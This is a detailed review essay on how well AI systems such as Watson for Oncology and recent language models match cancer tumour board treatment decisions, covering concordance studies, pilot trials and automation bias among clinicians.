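The largest recent study found the least agreement. Korean researchers gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 registry data on 13,614 patients with hepatocellular carcinoma (HCC), the most common liver cancer. The models' advice matched the treatment given in only 26.8% to 32.7% of cases, according to The ASCO Post's *HCC*. The patients were diagnosed between 2008 and 2020, so some of their treatments may now be out of date, and the models had no scans. But the disagreement was partly clinical, because doctors gave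 more weight than the models did to how well the liver still worked, and less to the tumour.

### Where agreement falls

Late-stage disease often lowers agreement. Krollmann and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the relevant guidelines and the cases of 30 patients who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or colorectal cancer. Its advice fully matched the German guidelines for all 10 patients in stage I, 5 of 10 in stage II, 6 of 8 in stage III and neither of the 2 in stage IV. In the Ankara colorectal study, disagreement with the board was also more common in stage IV. In lung cancer, however, Wu and colleagues found that IBM's Watson for Oncology generally agreed with doctors more often when the disease was advanced. It also agreed more often when the patient had a known gene mutation, perhaps because the mutation points to a particular drug. Agreement probably depends on whether a guideline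 gives one clear answer, which it often doesn't for late disease.

Recurrence has a more consistent effect. It raised disagreement in the colorectal study, and in the Athens study it multiplied the odds of a treatment disagreement by 2.79 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 5.12), while cancer type, stage and performance status had no independent effect. A likely reason is that earlier treatment limits what doctors can safely give next. The Athens figures need some caution because the paper dates its test of ChatGPT 5.0 to March 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model gave the answers.

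*Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) examined the worst answers that two models gave on 100 cases from Split, Croatia. In these answers, when scans left it unclear whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes, the models tended to propose more aggressive treatment without first recommending a biopsy.

The Split researchers also found advice that did not account for patients' other illnesses. One model recommended immunotherapy for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot without discussing the danger. Prabhakaran and colleagues list overtreatment of frail patients among the known failings of language models. In *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, ChatGPT disagreed with the board in 24 of 101 cases, and in 18 of those it advised radiotherapy when the board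 had not. Typical cases were small, symptomless meningiomas in elderly people.

The bias towards treatment is not universal, and newer models may have less of it. Krollmann and colleagues found as much undertreatment as overtreatment with GPT-5.4. In the colorectal study, neither patients' other illnesses nor their performance status significantly affected Gemini's agreement with the board.

Agreement can also fall when insurance coverage changes, even if the patients and the software stay the same. In one South Korean study that Wu and colleagues reviewed, Watson's recommendations matched the board's for 64.2% of patients with metastatic colorectal cancer. After health insurance began to pay for biologic drugs, agreement dropped to 20.3% because Watson still recommended the older chemotherapy. A hospital that relies on a published concordance figure should therefore check when and where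 it was measured.

The same model may give different answers for the same case. Krollmann and colleagues ran each case three times on different days and compared the answers under three sets of guidelines. All three runs agreed in only 61 of 90 combinations of patient and guideline. The researchers used the majority answer for their main results, but a doctor in a clinic will usually ask only once.

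### The OpenTumorBoard scores

In the studies that found high concordance, the models mostly had to choose the right broad category. Li and colleagues set a harder test with OpenTumorBoard, their collection of 611 cases from recorded board meetings. They held back 184 cases for testing and, for each one, gave the models a case summary and the slides shown at the meeting.

In the first task, nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) answered questions that had come up in the real discussions. A score of 5 meant an answer was clinically equivalent to the specialist's. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 3.43. Critical error rates ranged from 5.6% to 43.5% across the models, and medical models did no better than general ones. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro made unsupported claims in 11.8% of its answers, rising to 31.5% when it suggested clinical trials. Li and colleagues did not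 give this task to any of the leading proprietary models.

The second task did include those models. In it, 14 models simulated the whole discussion and wrote the board's conclusion. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, with 2.78 out of 5, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The score covered drug and other therapy, surgery, next steps and clinical trials, so a model could choose the right general approach and still lose points on the details. Some conclusions may also have depended on facts that came up only in the discussion and so weren't available to the models.

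Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, did all the scoring. Three doctors checked the reference answers for 15 cases and found them accurate, but nobody has compared Qwen's scores with scores from doctors, so it is hard to say what 2.78 would mean for a patient. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, but nobody seems to have published OpenTumorBoard results for them.

### Boards disagree with each other

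A concordance study treats the board's decision as the right answer, though another board might have decided differently. In the sarcoma ring trial, 21 specialist centres in Germany and Austria each recommended treatment for the same five patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer. Agreement between the centres was 33.3%, ranging from 9.3% to 61.9% depending on the patient. For a groin tumour, only three centres recommended the most common plan.

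In *The imitation game*, Li, Kalisa and colleagues (2025) put the same five cases to four language models, 21 times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, matching the centres' most common recommendation in three cases. For the groin tumour, it recommended radiotherapy followed by surgery all 21 times, but none of the 21 centres had chosen that. The centres' most common recommendation included regional hyperthermia (heating the area around the tumour), which many hospitals can't offer. In a case like this, an adviser would score badly against almost any single board, even if its advice were sensible.

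Boards also depart from guidelines, sometimes for good reasons. In the study by Krollmann and colleagues, the board and GPT-5.4 each fully followed the German guidelines in 21 of 30 cases. Both did so in 17 cases, only GPT-5.4 in four, and only the board in another four. In one of those last four, the software's deviation was major. We can't tell which advice was better without knowing why the board departed from the guideline.

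### When experts judge both plans

When the software and the board disagree, the software may be right. Experts can test this by comparing the two plans without knowing the source of either. In the Hyderabad study, the evaluators preferred ChatGPT's plan in 19.8% of all cases (21) and the board's in 13.2% (14), all of them partial matches. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results still give little support to the idea that the board is right whenever the two differ.

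In the Split study, two lung oncologists from other hospitals graded the board's decisions and the models' recommendations from 1 to 5, without knowing the source of each. In the first 50 cases, GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.90 and the board averaged 4.14. In the next 50, when the board knew about the comparison, the model averaged 4.79 and the board averaged 4.34.

But the two scores measured different things, because the model's averaged separate grades for further scans, further pathology tests and treatment, while the board's was a single overall grade. On treatment alone, GPT-5-Thinking scored 4.82 in the first group, still well ahead of the board, but 4.46 in the second, hardly better than the board. The two oncologists also agreed poorly about the board before they settled on joint grades (κ = 0.17). They may also have guessed which advice came from the AI, since a long, thorough AI answer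 seldom looks like meeting minutes.

In *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer*, raters gave four models' recommendations about the same scores as the treatment patients had actually received. With only 27 patients, the study could have detected only a large difference. Together, these comparisons make it likely that recent models sometimes improve on a board's plan, at least on paper, but they are too weak to show that the models do so on balance.

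### Why high agreement does not establish safety

Concordance gives every disagreement the same weight. If the board and the software chose different but accepted radiotherapy schedules for the 74-year-old man, it might make little difference to him. If the software recommended an operation he was too frail to survive, following that advice could kill him. An adviser with 95% concordance could therefore be more dangerous than one with 85%, depending on what each recommends in the remaining cases. Prabhakaran and colleagues found occasional life-threatening recommendations in the studies they reviewed.

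Most of the tests also gave the software better information than it would get in a busy clinic. In the pancreatic study, two researchers extracted each patient's data independently and a senior specialist settled any differences. A surgeon working alone would rarely prepare the data so carefully. The Split study was more realistic because the models received the original documents, some incomplete or out of order, but radiologists and pathologists had already interpreted the scans and tissue samples.

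None of these comparisons with boards measured whether patients would live longer on the AI's advice. In the Korean liver cancer study, which did track survival, patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's advice died at a lower rate if they had early disease (hazard ratio 0.74) and at a higher rate if they had advanced disease (1.65). Neither figure shows how following ChatGPT's advice would have affected survival. In advanced disease, doctors tended to depart from the guidelines for patients whose livers still worked well, and those patients would probably have lived longer anyway. HemaGuide's developers are preparing a clinical trial of its effect on care and long-term outcomes, according to DKFZ's *New AI system provides treatment recommendations for complex blood cancers*.

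In a concordance study, a tumour board also decides every case, so researchers can see where the AI's advice differs. A hospital that bypasses its board cannot make this comparison. Even at 95% concordance, about one patient in 20 would get different advice from what the board would have given, and nobody at the hospital would know which ones.

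## Studies and pilots that put AI advice into cancer decisions

Concordance studies compare recommendations without affecting care. In a smaller group of studies, clinicians saw AI advice while they could still change the treatment plan. In one of these, software apparently planned some patients' treatment without a tumour board. The earliest in this group used Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals in the 2010s.

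### Watson for Oncology

Watson took a patient's data and returned a list of treatments with supporting evidence. It labelled each option green (recommended), amber (for consideration) or red (not recommended), according to The Hospitalist. IBM trained it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and promoted it largely on how often its advice matched doctors' decisions. IBM advertised in a blog post that Watson had matched the tumour board at the Manipal cancer centre in Bangalore, India, in 96% of lung, 93% of rectal and 81% of colon cancer cases.

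IBM knew of serious problems with Watson by 2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes slides that a senior IBM health executive presented that summer. IBM's specialists and customers had found several unsafe recommendations. According to the slides, this was largely because Watson had been trained on a small number of invented patients and on the views of a few specialists for each type of cancer. Healthcare Dive reported that a doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM the hospital had bought Watson for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases.

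IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date, and said 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, according to Fortune (2018). Memorial Sloan Kettering believed that the unsafe examples came from system testing and that no real patient had received such advice, Advisory Board (2018) reported. Nobody has shown that Watson harmed a patient, but this is only mildly reassuring because a hospital would have had to look for such harm to find it. IBM later withdrew the product.

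Today's language models are trained on far more than a few invented cases, so Watson's errors are a poor guide to theirs. But Watson shows that agreement with a tumour board doesn't guarantee safe advice. IBM was advertising 93% agreement with a board in rectal cancer while its own staff were collecting examples of unsafe advice.

### The 136 changed decisions

*A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Manipal board also used Watson to reconsider its decisions on breast, lung, colon and rectal cancer cases from 2016 to 2018. The board first decided on a treatment, then reviewed its decision after seeing Watson's recommendation and the evidence for it. It changed 136 decisions (13.6%). Its stated reason was recent evidence for a newer treatment in 55% of the changes, a better personalised alternative in 30%, and new insights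 from patient data and clinical experience in 15%.

Somashekhar and colleagues treat all 136 changes as improvements, as does an IBM medical officer in Chief Healthcare Executive's *The Role of AI with Tumor Boards* (2019). They may be right about most of the changes. No board can read every new trial, and if Watson found one that the members had missed, the board was right to change the plan.

But the figure would be the same if the board had simply deferred to the AI. A recommendation with many references is hard to dispute, particularly at the end of a long list of patients. The doctors who changed their minds also gave the reasons themselves, and few would write that they did so because the AI's advice sounded confident.

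Some of the changes may have had little to do with Watson, because a board that looks at a case twice will sometimes decide differently the second time. In an earlier study of 638 breast cancer patients at Manipal, the board took a second, blinded look at the cases in which its original decision differed from Watson's. It changed its decision in 63% of them, according to Targeted Oncology, though new drugs probably explain many of these changes, since some of the original decisions were up to three years old.

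The numbers in the 1,000-case review are also hard to reconcile. Somashekhar and colleagues report 92% overall concordance, which leaves 80 disagreements, yet the board changed 136 decisions. Their figures for the four cancers average about 90%, which would leave roughly 96. Perhaps Watson's amber options counted as agreement, so the board could switch from an acceptable treatment to a preferred one in cases already counted as concordant. Or perhaps the researchers measured concordance after the changes, in which case Watson's influence raised the figure.

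The review does not report having independent specialists grade the old and new plans without knowing which was which, which could have separated correction from undue influence. Nor does it report a comparison group in which the board took a second look without Watson, which would have shown how many changes to expect anyway. It also has no data on how the patients fared. The board made every final decision, so Watson did not bypass it, but we cannot tell from the 13.6% whether Watson improved those decisions.

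### Triage of breast cancer cases in London

Watson had much less effect on clinicians at Guy's Cancer Centre in London than at Manipal. In *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system*, Martin, Ruta and colleagues gave 213 past breast cancer cases to two triage teams, each with an oncologist and a surgeon. The teams recorded their decisions, saw Watson's options and could then revise. One team changed one decision and the other changed three. These were senior clinicians reviewing fairly routine cases on paper, so the difference may be due more to the setting than to any resistance to influence.

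The study mainly aimed to find out which patients could skip the tumour board. The researchers built a decision tree that sent all stage 1 cases to Watson. It also sent stage 2 and 3 cases if the patient was under 50 and the tumour either had the HER2 growth receptor or lacked both HER2 and the oestrogen receptor. The tree sent 40.2% of cases to Watson, and in all of them Watson's general plan (surgery, chemotherapy, hormone therapy or radiotherapy) matched what the researchers defined as best local practice.

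That perfect score is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested the tree on random halves of the same 213 cases they had used to build it. They also counted some of Watson's disagreements as matches where American and British practice differed, assuming that IBM could adapt the software. Before this adjustment, Watson matched local practice on 85% of general plans and 70% of specific treatments. Best practice was the consensus of the four clinicians from the triage teams, who had by then seen Watson's options.

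Even without these problems, finding no mismatch in about 86 cases would be compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to about 3.5%. The sample also left out men and patients with recurrent, bilateral or metastatic disease. IBM paid for part of the data entry, and several researchers were former IBM employees.

The human teams also departed from best practice on specific treatments, such as the choice between removing a lump and removing the breast. One team matched best practice in 93% of cases and the other in 82%. Martin and colleagues warn that two-person triage could introduce unacceptable variation. Their warning supports more careful human triage as much as it supports using software.

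Martin and colleagues propose that a trained coordinator with no clinical role could apply the tree. Patients the tree sent to Watson would bypass the board at triage, though a doctor would still see them. Nobody in the study received treatment this way, and Martin and colleagues call for prospective trials before any routine use.

### The Ukrainian trial of AI without a board

The study by Ivashchuk and Hovornyan comes closest to directly testing AI that bypasses the tumour board. Its guideline-based system drafts and scores its own recommendations. At four regional cancer hospitals, 226 patients received a diagnosis and treatment plan from the board alone, 206 from the AI alone and 147 from both. For another 149 patients, doctors in general and rural hospitals used the AI on their own.

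If the description is accurate, software planned the treatment of 206 people at hospitals that had a working tumour board. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan do not report whether a specialist checked these plans before treatment began. They recorded how long each recommendation took and whether the diagnosis or plan later changed.

| | Board alone | AI alone | Board and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at the start | 226 | 206 | 147 |
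| Patients at six months | 203 | 197 | 129 |
| Plan changed by one month | 11.3% | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| Plan changed by six months | 25.1% (51) | 22.8% (45) | 15.5% (20) |
| Diagnosis changed by six months | 18.2% (37) | 19.8% (39) | 12.4% (16) |
| Reported time to a recommendation | 36.9 minutes | 22.4 minutes | 29.2 minutes |

At six months, fewer plans had changed with the AI alone than with the board alone, by 2.3 percentage points. The 95% interval for that difference is

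−2.3 ± 1.96 × √(25.1 × 74.9 / 203 + 22.8 × 77.2 / 197) = −2.3 ± 8.4

or roughly −11 to +6 points. The AI's plans could therefore have needed changing a good deal less often than the board's, or somewhat more often. To rule out a rate even five points worse than the board's, a trial would need about 1,200 patients in each group.

The combined group did 9.6 points better than the board alone (interval about 1 to 18). Ivashchuk and Hovornyan also report that it did significantly better than the AI alone, but their counts do not support this (7.3 points, interval −1 to 16). The counts also do not support their claim of a significant difference in changed diagnoses at six months.

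A changed plan is also an ambiguous outcome. Doctors change a plan when it was wrong, but also when a tumour shrinks faster than expected, a side effect appears or the patient wants to stop treatment. On this measure, a wrong plan that nobody re-examines counts as a success. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan did not analyse why plans changed, and they report nothing on survival, recurrence or complications.

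The paper does not describe how patients were assigned to groups or mention randomisation, and it does not compare the groups by stage or type of cancer. If doctors tended to send simpler cases to the AI, its plans would have needed fewer changes whatever the quality of its advice.

The study included only newly diagnosed patients aged 60 or under with no other serious illness, which excluded most of the people for whom a board's discussion matters most. The mean age was 37.6, although 219 of the 728 patients had lung cancer and 64 had prostate cancer. Both cancers mostly affect much older people, so either the selection was very unusual or the reported mean is wrong.

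In the combined group, 12% of patients dropped out of the analysis, compared with 4% in the AI-only group. One reason was that they later met an exclusion criterion, such as relapse. Patients who relapse usually need a new plan, so removing them could hide the changes that the study was meant to count.

The numbers also contain plain errors. Preparation and decision times for the AI alone were 19.7 and 2.1 minutes, which add up to 21.8, not the reported 22.4. For the combined group they were 26.9 and 4.9 minutes, which add up to 31.8, not the reported 29.2. With the corrected total, adding the AI to the board saved about 14% of the time, not the 21% that Ivashchuk and Hovornyan report. They also report that 19 patients in the combined group had a change in diagnosis or plan, but that 20 had a change in plan alone.

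The decision times raise a further doubt. A board working alone took 15.6 minutes to decide. The combined group should have taken at least as long, because its board also had to compare its recommendation with the software's, but it took 4.9 minutes. The board may have had better-prepared cases, or the researchers may have timed something else. But the board may also have seen the AI's answer and discussed the case less. If so, the AI partly bypassed the board in the group with the best results.

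It is also unclear which software the study tested. Patients needed six months of follow-up within a study that ran from 2023 to 2025, so GPT-5.1 came out too late to have advised them. Their advice must have come from earlier models, which Ivashchuk and Hovornyan don't name. The results are a good reason to run a randomised trial of boards with AI, but not to drop the board.

### Doctors outside cancer centres

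The 149 patients whose doctors used the AI alone could have provided the most useful evidence, because many such patients have no tumour board. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan only surveyed the 37 doctors and did not report what happened to these patients or how many of their plans changed.

Before the study, all 37 doctors reported needing more than half an hour to settle on a treatment plan. After six months, 23 of the 34 remaining doctors reported needing half an hour or less. All but one of the 34 rated the AI good or very good for treatment planning. However, only 20 agreed that it saved time, even though 23 had reported faster planning, and only 22 wanted to go on using it. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan attribute this to conservatism, but the doctors may just have had few cancer patients, or may have found entering the data more trouble than it was worth.

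*Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (April 2026) reports a similar gap. Three groups of clinicians rated an AI treatment planner from 1 to 5. The average score for freedom from safety concerns and misinformation was 4.80 among specialist oncologists, 4.40 among other doctors and 4.60 among advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. For saving time, the specialists gave it 5.00, while the other doctors gave it 3.89 and the advanced practice providers 3.60, although these two groups would need it most.

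Ratings like these measure whether advice looks right to the reader. A family doctor who has never planned cancer treatment may not spot a wrong plan, and would then rate it highly. A better test would give such doctors some cases with flawed advice and count how often they noticed.

### A live trial in Mainz

A head and neck cancer board at the University Medical Center in Mainz, Germany, used AI advice on real patients. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran two small language models, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary laptop so that no patient data left the hospital. The local ethics committee required the board to decide before seeing the models' advice. The board could then change its decision only if a model had raised something that the board had overlooked or misjudged.

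The board changed one of its 17 recommendations. It added an examination after Gemma flagged an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. Because of the ethics committee's rule, this was clearly a correction. With only 17 patients, the true rate of such changes could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%.

The treatment advice was less impressive. Board members judged Gemma's advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings (25 of 93) and gpt-oss-20b's in 17% (14 of 83). The models sometimes failed to account for earlier radiotherapy recorded in the documents they received, an omission that could lead to a dangerous second course. One model misclassified a diagnostic biopsy as surgical removal of the tumour. In seven cases gpt-oss-20b called for more tests and gave no clear recommendation.

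Larger models would very probably do better than these two, which had no guideline text to consult and were small enough to run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Having the board decide first would work just as well with a stronger model. It takes a few extra minutes per patient in the meeting and about 15 minutes of preparation, most of which a doctor already spends checking the referral. But people who have just agreed on a plan may be reluctant to reopen it, so the board may have dismissed some good suggestions.

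### Oxford's TrustedMDT

The University of Oxford's TrustedMDT software drafts a plan before the tumour board discusses the patient. One agent summarises the patient's records, a second works out the stage of the cancer and a third proposes treatment. The agents run inside Microsoft Teams, which the hospital already uses for its boards, and clinicians can add information or question the reasoning during the meeting.

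The approved pilot tests the system outside patient care. In the first phase, researchers compare its output with expert decisions on anonymised cases. In the second, clinicians from Oxford University Hospitals use it in simulated board meetings. Humans make the final decision throughout, and the Oxford team says further studies are needed before the system can be considered safe enough for clinical practice.

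Simulated meetings are a good way to test whether a draft shortens the discussion too much. The researchers could insert a wrong stage or an unsuitable treatment into some drafts and see whether the board noticed, with no risk to anyone. The published plan covers user experience and how well the system summarises cases, supports discussion and drafts plans, but does not mention such a test.

### Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator

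TrustedMDT runs on the Healthcare Agent Orchestrator, a Microsoft system that coordinates several AI agents. Most tests of the Orchestrator so far have covered the patient summary that a board reads before it decides. *Demo*, a Microsoft paper by Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025), tested its summaries on the anonymised records of 71 patients whose cases had gone to molecular tumour boards. The summaries contained 94% of the facts rated highly important, including facts that were only partly correct.

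The researchers used a language model to decide which facts were highly important, and its ratings exactly matched those of human reviewers only 60% of the time. They also left out any facts they couldn't find in the anonymised records. They did not test the Orchestrator's treatment recommendations against real decisions.

*A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator for Tumor Board* describes how doctors at the Mayo Clinic tried the system on old breast, liver and brain cancer cases, in a test environment that had no effect on care. Trainee oncologists needed about 14 minutes less per patient to review its summary than to write their own, which may be partly because they already knew some of the cases. Only five doctors took part in the survey, and the links from the summaries to the original notes were not always reliable. The researchers concluded that their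 results did not establish clinical safety.

Clinicians have nevertheless used AI summaries for real tumour board meetings. Microsoft quotes Stanford Medicine, whose boards see 4,000 patients a year, as saying it already uses summaries written by a GPT model. The diagnostics company Roche reports that clinicians who used AI summaries to prepare for tumour boards found them useful, although some summaries lacked clinical details. Both accounts come from companies with a commercial interest. In each case the board still decides on treatment, but it may base that decision on facts selected by software.

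*Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration* (Li, Hall and colleagues, 2026), presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, describes a study in which 16 oncologists prepared cases for a tumour board with two Microsoft systems, the general assistant Copilot and the Orchestrator. The oncologists were more willing to adopt the Orchestrator than Copilot. They were sceptical of the treatments that the AI recommended but often trusted its summaries too much. Source links and records of the AI agents' steps did not bring their trust into line with what the systems could do.

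We can't estimate how often a busy board would miss an error from sixteen people preparing cases for a study. But the pattern makes sense, because oncologists have strong opinions about treatment, whereas a summary looks like clerical work. It is also worrying, because if a summary leaves out radiotherapy from nine years ago, every specialist in the room can reason correctly and still recommend a dangerous plan. A hospital that automates the summary but keeps its board removes less human judgement than one that drops the board, but the loss may go unnoticed.

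Developers are already trying to do more than produce summaries. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* (2026) describes a project led by Tae Hyun Hwang at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to guide oncologists' treatment choices across all types of cancer. Hwang presented it in a conference session called "Agentic AI as the Oncologist".

### Patients who ask for a second opinion

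Patients do not need a hospital's permission to consult an AI. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions* (Flinn, 2026). In a March 2026 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, about one in three adults had used AI for health information in the past year. One in five of these users named the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason. These figures are not specific to cancer and do not count people who refused or delayed treatment because of an AI's answer.

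Much of this use does not involve choosing a treatment. Peter Yang, a former technology product manager, turned to AI when radiologists found a new mass in the chest of his mother, who had already had breast cancer three times. It helped him most in working out which referrals she needed, whom to call and how to fill in the forms, though he had expected it to be most useful for researching the disease.

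Other tools come closer to the board's work. OpenOncology, which anyone can download, uses a patient's genetic findings to rank possible drugs and collects evidence for an oncologist to review. None of the free tools that Flinn describes has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, and their developers generally present them as a way to prepare for talking with doctors. Used that way, they do not bypass the tumour board.

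Joel Granoff, a health care consultant in Texas, used ChatGPT to challenge his doctor's advice. In 2024 his PSA level rose and an MRI showed a suspicious area in the prostate, but a biopsy did not confirm cancer, and his doctor suggested waiting. Granoff gave ChatGPT his imaging, reports and a chart showing where the biopsy samples had been taken. The response was that the biopsy had missed the suspicious area. Granoff does have prostate cancer.

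The case is about diagnosis, but the same thing could happen with a treatment plan. It was published because the software was right, and people whom a chatbot sent for a needless biopsy are less likely to give interviews. A radiologist at a well-run tumour board might also have compared the scan with the biopsy chart, but Granoff could use ChatGPT and had no way to arrange that comparison.

Patients are at risk when an AI mixes good and bad advice in the same answer. AuntMinnie's *Are ChatGPT cancer treatment recommendations trustworthy?* describes an early test of ChatGPT in which 102 of 104 answers recommended treatment. All 102 included at least one option that agreed with American guidelines, but 35 also included at least one that did not. Current models are far better, so that share is probably lower now. An oncologist would usually recognise the wrong option, but a patient reading the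 answer at home might choose it because it sounds easier to bear than surgery.

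## Automation bias in treatment decisions

An oncologist is better placed than a patient to recognise wrong treatment advice, but expertise does not rule out automation bias.

Clinicians make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice from software, and an error of omission when they overlook something because the software did not flag it. Suppose an AI treatment adviser proposes an operation for the 74-year-old man with the rectal tumour. If he is too frail for the operation and his surgeon agrees to it anyway, she makes an error of commission. Suppose instead that the proposed treatment is sound, but the software does not flag a lung nodule mentioned in his CT report. The surgeon makes an error of omission if she overlooks the nodule because no warning appeared, but would have noticed it when working alone.

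Following a machine's advice is often justified. A surgeon could harm patients by ignoring an adviser that is right more often than she is. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. To measure this, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided alone and whether the advice was right. Nobody knows whether Watson's advice was right in the 136 cases where the Manipal tumour board changed its decision, so the changes could reflect automation bias, justified trust or both.

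*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that a case reveals nothing about reliance if the clinician and the software agree from the start. Similarly, if clinicians see the AI's plan before forming their own, the hospital can't know what they would have decided without it.

### Why clinicians accept wrong advice

Accepting an AI's treatment plan saves a surgeon effort, because checking it properly means rereading the pathology report, the scan reports and the guideline, which takes nearly as long as making the plan. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes over-reliance partly to this effort, since people are more likely to catch an AI's mistakes when checking is much easier than doing the task themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that users defer more as advice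 becomes harder to verify. Treatment plans are probably among the harder kinds of advice to verify, because the evidence is spread over several documents and the result may not be known for years.

A good record can also make people less watchful. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey attribute automation bias to how people divide limited attention, in an influential 2010 account summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). A surgeon who has seen 50 sensible plans in a row has good reason to spend her time on something else, and she may then miss an error in the next one.

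Time pressure seems to increase reliance on AI, though the evidence comes from pathology. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images they had only ten seconds. Their average reliance was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it.

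The experts abandoned right judgements for wrong ones equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. But when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. A ten-second countdown is also a poor imitation of a tumour board with 60 patients on its list, where the pressure comes from the number of cases.

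The same experiment measured anchoring, the influence of early information on later judgement. The experts' final estimates gave almost as much weight to the AI's estimate (0.44) as to their own earlier one (0.55). Such weighting can be sensible when the two estimates are independent and of similar quality, but the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though by less. More experienced experts relied less on the AI's estimates.

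Nobody can average two treatment plans. A surgeon who starts from a plan to operate will probably think about how to adjust the operation before asking whether the patient should have one.

An override can also be hard to defend. A surgeon rarely has to explain why she followed the software, but if she rejects its advice she may have to justify this to colleagues and, if the patient does badly, to his family. There is little direct evidence on how much this matters to cancer doctors. In an experiment with lay people, *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that individuals were much less confident in their decisions when they went against the AI.

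### Switching treatments in simulated myeloma cases

The most direct evidence on cancer treatment comes from Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*. They showed 32 physicians 12 versions of an invented patient, a 62-year-old man newly diagnosed with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The versions differed in his fitness, his genetic risk and whether he had kidney or lung disease. For each version, the physicians chose between two treatments labelled only "red" and "blue".

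Participants first saw the results of a simulated randomised trial, which always showed that the red treatment held the disease back for longer than the blue one, with similar side effects. They chose a treatment, then chose again after seeing a simulated model's predictions for the individual patient. They made a third choice after reading about the model's training data and its performance in outside tests.

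In six of the 12 scenarios, the model predicted no survival benefit from red. The table gives the share of physicians who switched to blue after seeing its predictions.

| Scenario | Would he have qualified for the trial? | Was the model trained on similar patients? | Predicted side effects | Switched to blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | Yes | Similar to the trial | 66% |
| D | Yes | Yes | Worse with red | 88% |
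| G | No | Yes | Similar to the trial | 56% |
| H | No | Yes | Worse with red | 72% |
| K | No | No | Similar to the trial | 72% |
| L | No | No | Worse with blue | 31% |

In five of these scenarios, 56% to 88% of the physicians switched before learning anything about how the model was trained or tested. Hussain and colleagues interpret this as a sign of automation bias.

The patient in scenario K was too unwell to have qualified for the trial, and the model's training data included nobody like him. After 23 physicians (72%) had switched to blue, the researchers disclosed the gap in the training data. Only three of the 32 (9.4%) then changed their choice again, although confidence fell. In an interview afterwards, one physician described the warning as a disclaimer and "not a big deal" because the model had performed well. The physicians had seen good test results alongside the warning, but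 good average results are weak evidence about a kind of patient missing from the training data. The same warning had more effect in scenario L, where nine physicians (28%) changed their choice.

Switching to personalised evidence can be reasonable. A trial reports an average, and a man with high-risk genetics may not respond like the average patient. In scenarios G and H he would not have qualified for the trial, while the model was trained on data from patients like him. The physicians also seem to have paid attention to the model's predictions, since they switched most often when its side-effect predictions also counted against red and least often when those predictions counted against blue.

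This objection is strong. The data were invented, so neither treatment was the right answer and no switch can count as an error. Switching is harder to defend in scenario C, where the trial applied to the patient and the side effects were similar. The paper does not make clear whether the model predicted that blue would do better than red or only equally well. If only equally well, the prediction was no reason to abandon red, which the trial favoured, yet 66% switched. In every scenario, the physicians could have asked whether the model was reliable before acting on it.

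The design may have encouraged switching. The display labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level", which makes the predictions sound more relevant. The physicians also had to pick one of the two treatments, so they couldn't order another test or ask a colleague.

Of the 32 participants, 16 were residents in internal medicine, 13 were training in blood diseases and cancer, and only three were fully qualified specialists. Of the physicians invited, 11% agreed to take part. Experienced myeloma specialists would probably switch less often, since they could compare the predictions with patients they had treated. But if a hospital bypasses its tumour board, the doctor who reads the AI's advice may well know less about myeloma than these trainees did.

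Fully qualified specialists respond to AI advice about treatment. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, gave specialists and trainees the records of past patients and asked them to set the radiation dose for the rest of each patient's treatment. Participants chose a dose before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. They changed 57% of their decisions for lung cancer and 47% for liver cancer, usually moving towards the AI's dose.

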